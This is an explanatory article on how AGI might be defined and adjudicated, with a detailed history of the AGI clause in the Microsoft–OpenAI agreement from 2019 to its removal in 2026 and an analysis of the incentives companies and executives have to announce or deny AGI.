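# Who decides that an AI system has reached AGI or a new capability level

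## What a declaration of AGI is and who has been asked to make one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle a broad range of intellectual work roughly as well as people can, or better. Deciding whether a system has reached it takes more than a test score, because someone must also choose a definition of AGI, decide which evidence bears on it, and name the person or body whose answer will stand. The AGI Society, a learned society for researchers in the field, reported in its review *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It also reported that the executives who announced AGI's arrival with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave no definition or threshold.

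People have still wanted an answer, because licenses, payments and wagers now depend on it. They have asked company boards, forecasters and test makers, among others, and these groups do not all have the same idea of AGI.

### Two definitions

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI applied the term AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter does not list the occupations this covers or include a test for whether a system meets the definition.

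*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its two dimensions are performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Performance runs from Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th) and Exceptional (the 99th) to Superhuman (better than everybody). A system is either narrow, if it does a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, or general, if it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill. On this grid, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold is Superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 were Emerging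 AGI because they wrote short essays competently but did most other things less well.

A system's grade is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. Who counts as skilled depends on the task. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits what many earlier writers meant by "AGI". They do not require deployment, since legal, social or safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

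They also propose no benchmark or pass mark. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably short of 100 percent, and they leave the exact share as an open research question. A critic can show that a system is not AGI by finding tasks that people typically can do and the system cannot, but a judgment that it is AGI remains a working assumption because testers can always add another task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports another objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

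Suppose an AI office assistant does as well as the 60th percentile of adults skilled at the task on 95 of every 100 non-physical tasks in an agreed list, and can learn a new skill from a manual. It starts work only when a person gives it a job, and it stops when the job is done. On the DeepMind grid it is a Competent AGI, because it exceeds the required 50th percentile on what would ordinarily count as "most" tasks. Its lack of initiative does not count against it, because Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. Under OpenAI's Charter the same assistant is not AGI, whatever its scores, because it is not "highly autonomous".

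Suppose the assistant's developer then lets it plan its own work for weeks at a time. Whether it meets the Charter's definition now depends on whether "economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying, which the assistant cannot do, and whether "outperform humans" means beating a typical worker or nearly all of them. The Charter leaves both questions open. Morris and colleagues read OpenAI's threshold as closest to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, and on that reading the assistant still falls far short. They also point out that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, in which case an assistant that nobody has put to work might not qualify, however good it is.

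DeepMind researchers have since used other standards for AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, across ten mental faculties such as memory, attention and social cognition. In September 2026 the company launched an institute for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that its opening essay defines AGI more strictly, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. If the assistant's five failures in every hundred all involve remembering last week's conversation, it is a Competent AGI on the 2023 grid but not an AGI by the institute's standard. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, co-wrote both the 2023 paper and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and is a director of the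 institute.

Other researchers disagree at least as widely. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI came with language models several years ago, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to be trained on the whole internet first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably not even agree on the year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

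In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested whether six positions on what AGI is support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim if the tasks were chosen favorably. The DeepMind grid, a battery modeled on human intelligence tests, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it. The economic definition was inconclusive without data on how much labor AI had replaced, and under the last position a yes-or-no verdict makes no sense. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are one person's and out of date. The disagreement over definitions matters while AI is between the easiest threshold and the hardest,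 which is where Musser's account puts the AI of September 2026. It would matter much less once a system was strong enough to pass every test on such a list, which could happen.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that no general-purpose program can perfectly judge whether agents are AGI. Such a program would have to accept the code of any agent, always finish, and output 1 exactly when the agent counts as AGI under conditions fixed beforehand. This is impossible if at least one agent qualifies and at least one does not, because AGI status depends on what an agent does and not on how its code is written. No algorithm can decide a property of that kind for every program, just as none can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The result has little practical effect, because a panel has to rule on only one system, with a finite set of tests and some tolerance for error, and the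 theorem leaves that possible.

### The six parts of an adjudication

Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant announces that it is AGI. Any attempt to settle such a claim has six parts, even if nobody writes them down: the claim, the criterion, the evidence, the judge, the consequence and the route of appeal.

A declaration of AGI has to identify one version of one system on one date, which is harder than it seems. The AGI Society warns that when a company demonstrates abilities across several systems, no single system necessarily has all of them. Burnell and colleagues add that how intelligent a model seems depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, much as a person seems better at arithmetic with a calculator.

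The criterion is the written condition that the AI system must meet. It can be financial rather than a test of ability. According to Willison's short history of the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, the criterion was at one stage a profit of about $100 billion.

Burnell and colleagues want the evidence to come from tasks the developer has never seen, so that the model cannot have trained on the answers. They want people to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. They also want a stated margin of uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers to the same task on different tries.

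The developer itself may decide whether its system has reached AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quotes OpenAI's rule at the time that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide until OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that these payments would instead continue through 2030, regardless of its technical progress, and the announcement did not mention the panel. That same month Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that AI labs should not alone make the key decisions about AI. He used the term AGI without defining it and did not say who should decide whether it has been reached.

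The consequence is whatever changes once the judge has answered, and it affects how much proof it is reasonable to require. Aguilera Briones observes that more false alarms are acceptable under a rule meant to trigger protective measures early than under one that awards contractual rights. The same test results might therefore be enough to justify extra security around the assistant but not to end somebody's license.

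A route of appeal lets a losing party challenge the ruling. This differs from a power to rewrite the criterion, though the two are easy to confuse. If the assistant fails and its developer persuades the judge that the test had faulty questions, the developer has appealed successfully. If the developer instead gets the pass mark lowered after seeing the score, the criterion has changed. Aguilera Briones considers any threshold that somebody can change in this way unstable, no matter who changes it.

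### Declaring, verifying, resolving and certifying

Declaring AGI means stating that a system has reached it. Anyone can do so, though a contract may give one party's declaration special force.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI, distinguishes a false declaration from an honest one that describes something the rules do not allow. Claims about AGI can go wrong in the same two ways. A developer might report a score its system never achieved, which a rerun of the test would expose. Or it might report a true score that does not amount to AGI, and a rerun would not settle that dispute because it is over the criterion. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that checks scores on its own puzzle tests, distinguishes verifying a score from establishing AGI. The AGI Society cites the foundation's caution that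 even a model that masters the latest test, ARC-AGI-3, has not thereby been shown to be AGI.

Resolving a forecasting question or a betting market means closing it according to its written terms. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) lists the conditions of an AGI question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They include a two-hour adversarial Turing test (judges try to tell the machine from a person), high marks on difficult cognitive tests, and the assembly of a model car. The assistant would fail because it has no hands to assemble the car, although physical work does not count in DeepMind's grid.

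Certifying a system means attesting that it has reached a defined level on a published scale. The certificate is only as informative as the scale. In 2024 OpenAI told its staff about a five-level scale that runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization, and Goldman noted that the scale doesn't mention AGI. Someone could therefore certify a system at the top level without settling whether it is AGI.

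In the same week, a developer could declare that its assistant is AGI, a test maker confirm the assistant's score, and a certifier refuse it a certificate, while a market on whether the company would make such an announcement pays out and the Metaculus question stays open. These outcomes are compatible, so they don't imply that anyone made a mistake.

### The kinds of adjudicator

| Adjudicator | Who appoints it | What it looks at | What follows from its answer |
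|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | The company's owners or controlling body | Whatever staff and officers present, including unreleased models | The company's own policies and any contract terms that refer to the board's decision take effect |
| Contractual panel | The parties to the contract | One party's declaration, plus the material the contract lets the panel see | Licenses or payments between the parties change |
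| Benchmark verifier | The organization that runs the test | A model's results on that test, ideally on questions kept from the public | A confirmed score appears in public; no legal right changes |
| Forecasting platform | The platform's operators | Public evidence, set against the question's written conditions | The question closes, and forecasters' accuracy scores change |
| Prediction market | The market's operator, under its rules | The event that the contract describes, such as a company's announcement | Traders win or lose money |
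| Court | The state, though a party must bring the case | A contract or statute, testimony, and documents that the court can order | A judgment binds the parties, usually with a right of appeal |
| Regulator | A legislature creates it and a government usually names its heads | Filings, documents and tests that the law lets it demand | Duties, restrictions or fines |
| Independent certifier | A government or an accrediting body, depending on the proposal | Test results and whatever access the developer or the law grants | A certificate on which buyers, insurers or regulators may rely |
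| Learned society | Its members | Published results and the research literature | Nothing in law; researchers and the press may take notice |

A developer's board can see more than any outsider, but it answers for a company with a large stake in the result. Benchmark verifiers, forecasters and learned societies mostly work from released models and published results, so they largely cannot assess a model that a company keeps private. The contract determines what a contractual panel can see. Courts and regulators can compel disclosure within legal limits, but a court acts only when somebody sues, and it would then rule on what "AGI" means in a particular contract or statute.

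## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended in part on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This is the best-documented contract with an AGI trigger, though much of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks and court exhibits. The two companies rewrote the clause several times, changing what counted as AGI, who decided, and what followed from the decision. They removed it before OpenAI had publicly invoked it.

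### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn only up to a fixed cap, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. In return Microsoft got exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When it announced the deal, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", but AGI itself would stay with the nonprofit.

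The public learned the contract's definition only in May 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, in The Verge, quoted the wording, which matched the Charter's except that it said "a highly autonomous system" instead of "highly autonomous systems". The singular could have mattered in a dispute. Under the Charter, a company with one model that does legal work and another that designs circuits might argue that its systems together outperform people, but the contract seems to require a single system that can do all the work. The contract's definition is otherwise as open to interpretation as the Charter's.

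The six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", according to a rule that VentureBeat described in November 2023 after an OpenAI employee quoted it from the company's website. That system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (IP is intellectual property). On that wording, Microsoft would have kept its license to earlier models. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a broader effect, the end of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's wording fits the narrower reading better, as does GeekWire's account that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

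VentureBeat asked two lawyers whether a board could properly make such a decision, and both thought it unusual. Suzy Fulton, who advises technology startups, pointed out that this board's duty was to a mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and that OpenAI wanted a majority of directors to hold no equity in the company. Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago Law School saw no legal obstacle, since a company may reserve important questions for its directors. But he expected trouble between Microsoft, a for-profit investor, and the nonprofit that controlled the business. If the nonprofit took its mission seriously, he thought, the two could end up in a "big dispute".

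Court records suggest that the board was in a weaker position to judge than the rule implied. Three of the six directors in November 2023 were OpenAI executives. Two of the other three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had learned of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier from screenshots on social media, according to testimony quoted by GeekWire. Altman answered that the launch used existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. But Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed", and directors who learned of a public launch this way might not be told promptly about an unreleased model that met the contractual definition of AGI.

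The board was not insulated from Microsoft either. Microsoft had no seat on it and learned of the board's decision to fire Altman, on November 17, 2023, only minutes before Altman did. But over the following days, Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and two of his colleagues about possible new directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire compares this to a shadow veto. The passages it quotes from the messages don't concern AGI, but as directors, the candidates would have had the power to end Microsoft's license to OpenAI's later models.

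### 2023: a test of profit

In 2023 the companies added a financial criterion. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that Microsoft and the other early investors could claim. Those profits were about $100 billion. The Information reported the criterion and the figure in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes the passage.

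The figure was the sum of the capped returns that OpenAI's early investors could receive. OpenAI's systems would therefore have to be capable of generating enough money to pay Microsoft everything it could claim before Microsoft lost its rights to later technology. The columnist Matt Levine had imagined something similar in a 2023 hypothetical that Willison also quotes. In it, OpenAI's board hands the investors a check for their capped return and says goodbye. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had written to colleagues in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, so she doubted that it constrained anyone much.

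The relationship between the profit test and the older definition is less clear. The Information's wording suggests that the profit test replaced the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents it as an addition, so that a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the money. An advertising system that could earn $100 billion and do nothing else would pass a test of profit alone but fail the combined test. A system that could do nearly every job, but that OpenAI meant to give away, might fail both, depending on whether "ability to generate" profit includes profit that the owner chooses not to make.

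Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract called the financial threshold "sufficient AGI" and that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to say it had met the threshold. This seems to contradict Nolan (2025), who writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived. Most likely, the contract had two tracks. OpenAI's board could declare AGI by itself under the 2019 definition, but a claim of "sufficient AGI" required both meeting the financial threshold and getting Microsoft's consent. This would have been an odd arrangement, since it gave each company some power over a decision in which their interests were opposed.

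Reports also differ on what a declaration would have meant for Microsoft by then. The Decoder, again citing The Information, reported that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Later accounts describe Microsoft as still in danger of losing access. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it was years from meeting the profit test, and an early declaration by the board was the more immediate risk to Microsoft.

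### 2025: the dispute over removing the clause

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure. This affected the clause in two ways. A threshold based on the sum of the investors' caps would be meaningless without them, so the companies would have to revise or drop it. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, investors who had contributed a majority of the capital had to approve "Major Decisions" such as a change of structure, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

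Microsoft could not prevent OpenAI's board from declaring AGI, but it could block OpenAI's restructuring. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. Nolan reports that observers saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement based on one high-performing model. Windows Central noted that Microsoft could have sued, alleging bad faith, but would have risked getting stuck in court. A court would also have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means, probably for the first time.

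Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, according to Wired. Wired also described an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which reportedly could have complicated a declaration of AGI. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) described a five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff that year. They reported that "Agents", at level three, spend several days taking actions for a user, and that AI at level four comes up with innovations. OpenAI's leaders considered the scale a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for feedback.

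A published scale could make it harder for OpenAI's board to declare AGI, because the contract required a yes-or-no decision rather than a grade. If OpenAI had written in a research paper that its best model was at level two, and its board had declared AGI the next year, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked which level the new model had reached and why that level counted as AGI. Goldman noticed that OpenAI had left AGI off its 2024 scale. This preserved the board's freedom to decide, whether or not anyone at the company intended that. Marking AGI on the scale would have given OpenAI a criterion it could cite in its own favor, but also one that it could visibly fail to meet.

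Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11, 2025, and gave themselves 45 days to agree on the terms. Microsoft described the memorandum as non-binding. The final agreement followed on October 28.

### October 2025: an expert panel

Under the new agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. The companies described these as two separate steps, although GeekWire wrote that the panel itself would make the declaration. The announcement gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process, so if OpenAI built a system that every expert regarded as AGI but did not declare it, the panel would have nothing to verify.

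The agreement also took much of the weight off the answer. OpenAI listed the terms in a joint announcement with Microsoft.

| Subject | Position before AGI | Effect of a verified declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Research IP (confidential methods used to develop models and systems) | Microsoft has rights through 2030 | Microsoft's rights end early |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue | The agreement to share revenue ends |
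| Exclusivity | Microsoft has exclusive IP rights, and only its Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses | Exclusivity ends |
| Model and product IP | Microsoft has rights through 2032 | No change, and the rights cover models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Microsoft's shareholding | About 27 percent | No change |

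Microsoft would thus keep access to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and this was what it had most reason to fear losing. A ruling could end Microsoft's right to the research methods early, but that right would expire in 2030 anyway. The revenue share was the largest item still at stake.

The companies tied different terms to different events. Revenue sharing and research rights would last until the panel verified AGI. Exclusivity would last "until" AGI, with no mention of a declaration or a panel. Another term limited the computing power of any models that Microsoft built toward AGI with OpenAI's IP before AGI was declared. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, Microsoft's computing limit would have lapsed in March, but OpenAI would have kept sharing revenue until September. It is unclear whether the limit would have returned if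 the panel had rejected the declaration. The full contract may have covered this, but the companies did not publish it.

The terms were similarly unclear about models that OpenAI keeps to itself. The companies counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, which Microsoft would lose its rights to once AGI was verified. But they also said that research IP excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and architecture, and that Microsoft kept its rights to those. Nolan took this to mean that Microsoft would not get the weights of research models. A developer's first AGI could well be an unreleased model, so the clause was hard to interpret in one of the cases where it was most likely to apply.

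The companies published nothing about how the panel would work. They did not name its members or say who would choose them, and OpenAI declined to comment on this when The Verge asked. They gave no criteria and did not quote the definition the panel would apply. They did not say whether members could test an unreleased model themselves or would have to rely on what OpenAI gave them. They also did not say how many votes a ruling would need, which can decide the outcome when each company picks some of the members. Nor did they say whether the losing side could appeal, or whether OpenAI could declare the same system again a month after a rejection with better evidence.

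### The case for the panel and the criticism of it

The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* made the plainest case for outside judges. It argued that an announcement of AGI would shake financial markets, and that it makes little sense for one company to trigger this alone using a term Altman himself called "hugely overloaded". TechRadar also welcomed the prospect of outsiders checking the company's enthusiasm. Microsoft gained a more concrete benefit because OpenAI could no longer end the revenue share or Microsoft's research rights on its own, and Nolan counted the panel as a win for Microsoft.

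TechRadar gave the companies too much credit when it argued that the deal turned AGI from a buzzword into a formal technical milestone. A panel can make a vague criterion workable by building up a record of reasoned decisions, as courts do with words like "reasonable", but this panel would probably have ruled only once or twice. Without a published standard, the public would have learned from its ruling that some experts agreed with OpenAI, but very little about what they had agreed to.

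Critics focused on this vagueness. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that a scientific milestone had become a bargaining chip, and that Altman and Nadella had shown in a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition nor a timeline. A second Decoder article noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before he signed a deal that relied on it. It also quoted Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on their plan to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" when the time came. Deferring the definition may be sensible in a research program, where nobody is owed anything if the goal moves, but the other party to a contract has already paid for a particular meaning.

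*OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters analysis from early 2026, compared the clause with triggers in other industries. Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of a very large disaster on to investors. Early versions were loosely worded, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. The industry has since moved toward triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of biotechnology companies similarly make later payments depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

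Wind speed works because the parties agreed on a measurement that requires almost no judgment, and no such measurement exists for AGI. A drug approval does require judgment, but the agency's procedures and staff exist independently of the merger. The October panel, like the agency, left the decision to experts, but Microsoft and OpenAI, whose money depended on the result, negotiated its rules privately. There were also no earlier cases from which either company could have predicted a ruling.

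An episode from late 2025 shows why a formal step for declaring AGI is useful. Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", adding that people had not really noticed and that the world had not changed much. Nadella had dismissed AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed a far more demanding test, economic growth of 10 percent a year. If the contract had depended on what OpenAI's leaders believed or said in public, Altman's remark might have started a lawsuit. There is no sign that either company treated it as a declaration.

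### 2026: from "unchanged" to removed

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the October terms still stood. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The companies again did not quote the definition, so readers could not tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit test, or something agreed in October.

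Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped. Microsoft's license to models and products would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

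The companies did not use the term AGI in the announcement or write that they had abolished the clause. Willison inferred that the clause had ended from the phrase about technology progress, and he marked this as his own reading. Field reached the same conclusion more firmly in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, writing that the panel was gone, that no terms depended on AGI any longer, and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI.

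A comparison with the October terms mostly supports them. The revenue share now ended on a date or at a cap, and the exclusive license was already over, so AGI could not end either one. OpenAI's summary does not mention Microsoft's research rights, which were to last until verification or through 2030, or the limit on computing power for Microsoft's own AGI models. Based on the announcement alone, part of the AGI trigger could have survived in those two terms. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, removed most of the remaining doubt in September 2026 when he said that the term "AGI" no longer has a contractual role.

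There is no public record that the companies ever appointed anyone to the panel. They may have chosen people privately, or agreed only on a method for choosing them if needed, which is common in contracts that provide for arbitration. OpenAI made no public declaration under the contract in the six months between the two agreements, so a panel would have had nothing to rule on.

The reasons for dropping the trigger were probably practical. The companies said the amendment would provide certainty and "greater predictability". OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would have had to tell buyers that about a fifth of its revenue would go to Microsoft until unnamed experts agreed that it had reached AGI, a term that was undefined. Altman had also told CNBC after the February funding round that AGI was now a "near-term thing" and that the company had therefore stopped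 making deals that end when it arrives. The clause had posed little risk to Microsoft in 2019 because AGI seemed remote, but as AGI came to seem close, both companies had reason to replace the trigger with a fixed date.

The trial that made the 2019 definition public did not settle its meaning. Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". The Information observed that AGI was present throughout the proceedings but was not discussed directly, although Musk's claims centered on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

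AGI may also remain a condition in another of OpenAI's deals. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that part of Amazon's contribution to the February funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. This does not contradict what Altman told CNBC, because achieving AGI would release Amazon's money, not end the deal. Such a condition would give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Amazon a reason to ask who had verified the claim.

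## Who gains from announcing AGI and who gains from denying it

Most people who have publicly said that AGI is here, is close, or is a useless term had money or legal rights at stake at the time. They may still be right, but their stake makes their statements weaker evidence. A statement is better evidence if the speaker would have lost something by being wrong, or would have gained more by saying the opposite.

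### When a declaration pays

Suppose a contract rewards a company for reaching AGI, and some judge will uphold or reject its declaration. Let q be the company's own estimate of the chance that the judge upholds it. Let B be what the company gains in that case, and P what a rejection costs it in legal fees, lost credibility and soured relations with the other party. On average, the company gains by declaring when

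q × B > (1 − q) × P.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. They are equal when q is P / (B + P), so the company should declare whenever it thinks its chance is higher than that.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft can illustrate this, though the figures come from different dates. Quartz (2026), relaying a CNBC source, put them at 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, seven months after the companies had dropped the AGI trigger. OpenAI calculates that figure partly by projecting customers' recent usage over a whole year, so it is not what the company earned. Twenty percent of $50 billion is $10 billion a year. If the trigger had still applied, and a rejected declaration of AGI would have cost OpenAI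 $2 billion (an invented figure), OpenAI would have broken even on average with a 2/12, or about 17 percent, chance of the declaration being accepted.

B equals one year's payments if the company's alternative to declaring now is to wait a year and declare with better evidence. If the alternative is never to declare, B also includes the payments from later years.

The October 2025 agreement probably made B smaller. OpenAI announced that it would make its revenue-share payments "over a longer period of time". A later payment costs less in today's money, so canceling it saves less. Suppose OpenAI owed the $10 billion in five equal yearly installments, starting in a year, and discounted future money at 10 percent a year. Canceling the debt would then be worth about $7.6 billion. This reasoning assumes that a verified declaration would have canceled only the share of revenue earned afterward.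 If it would also have canceled unpaid installments on earlier revenue, slower payment would have left more to cancel, and B could have grown. The companies did not publish which payments a declaration would have canceled.

| Illustration | B | P | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's payments, due at once | $10 billion | $2 billion | 17% |
| The same payments spread over five years | $7.6 billion | $2 billion | 21% |
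| Four years' payments, without discounting | $40 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| One year's payments, with a much costlier rejection | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

An outsider who can estimate B and P can also use a declaration to infer the minimum chance of winning that OpenAI thought it had. With the numbers in the first row, a declaration would show only that OpenAI put its chance above 17 percent. With those in the last row, it would show that OpenAI thought it was more likely than not to win. A contract could therefore make declarations more informative by making failed ones expensive. This reasoning assumes that the company cared only about money. A nonprofit board with a duty to its mission might have chosen not to declare AGI even with a 90 percent chance of winning.

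Microsoft had the opposite interest. It would have lost the $10 billion a year, but its stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI would have returned part of that, leaving a net loss of roughly $7.3 billion a year. If disputing a declaration had cost $100 million (also invented), Microsoft would have gained on average by disputing any declaration it had more than about a 1.4 percent chance of defeating. It would have opposed good and bad declarations alike, so a panel could have learned almost nothing from its objection.

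In April 2026 the companies replaced this arrangement with a cap on OpenAI's total payments. Reuters (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the cap was $38 billion. If it counts only payments made after the amendment, OpenAI would reach it in just under four years at $10 billion a year, most of a year before the payments were due to end anyway. OpenAI gave up the chance of a larger saving that depended on AGI in return for this cap, which applies whether or not AGI is reached.

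### Reasons to announce

Even without a contract, a company can gain from saying that it has reached AGI or soon will. Fortune (2025) observed that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, and that many researchers regard them as marketing. OpenAI particularly needed investors' confidence by late 2026. According to Landymore, its revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20 percent below what it had hoped for, and it was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round while preparing to go public.

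Companies that supply AI developers also benefit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, said "We've achieved AGI" in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Customers who believe him have more reason to order chips. Recruitment is a less visible motive. A lab that seems likely to build AGI first can attract researchers whom it could not win on pay alone. OpenAI needed that advantage in its early years, when Google was offering the same people compensation that Elon Musk later described in court papers as lavish.

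The end of the AGI clause removed OpenAI's contractual reason to announce AGI, but also the judge who could have rejected the announcement. When P falls to almost nothing, so does the break-even chance, however small B is. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that "AGI" had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

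That goes slightly too far, because customers and investors can still be disappointed. Predictions carry less of this risk, since nobody can check them yet. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, as Fortune (2026) reported. He could revise the date if he turned out to be wrong. If a company announces that AGI has arrived, investors can immediately ask why its revenue isn't growing.

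### Reasons to deny it, or to avoid the word

In February 2025, Satya Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and proposed 10 percent annual economic growth as a test. Both positions suited Microsoft, which stood to lose rights if AGI was declared. Developed countries grow by about 2 percent a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, so a contract with Nadella's test would have protected Microsoft for a long time. He may well have believed that growth is the best measure, but his saying so is weak evidence for it because Microsoft stood to benefit.

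Sam Altman's motives are harder to work out. When he played down the term in August 2025, during the restructuring talks, he might have eased Microsoft's fear of a sudden declaration, but he also made OpenAI's power to declare AGI look less useful as leverage. He may also have been sincere. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* quotes an OpenAI post from that March that had already described AGI as one stage in gradual progress toward more useful systems.

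Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August Fortune (2025) counted him among those backing away from the goal. As a prominent technology investor, he probably gained more from excitement than from caution, so an outsider can learn somewhat more from his retreat than from Nadella's skepticism.

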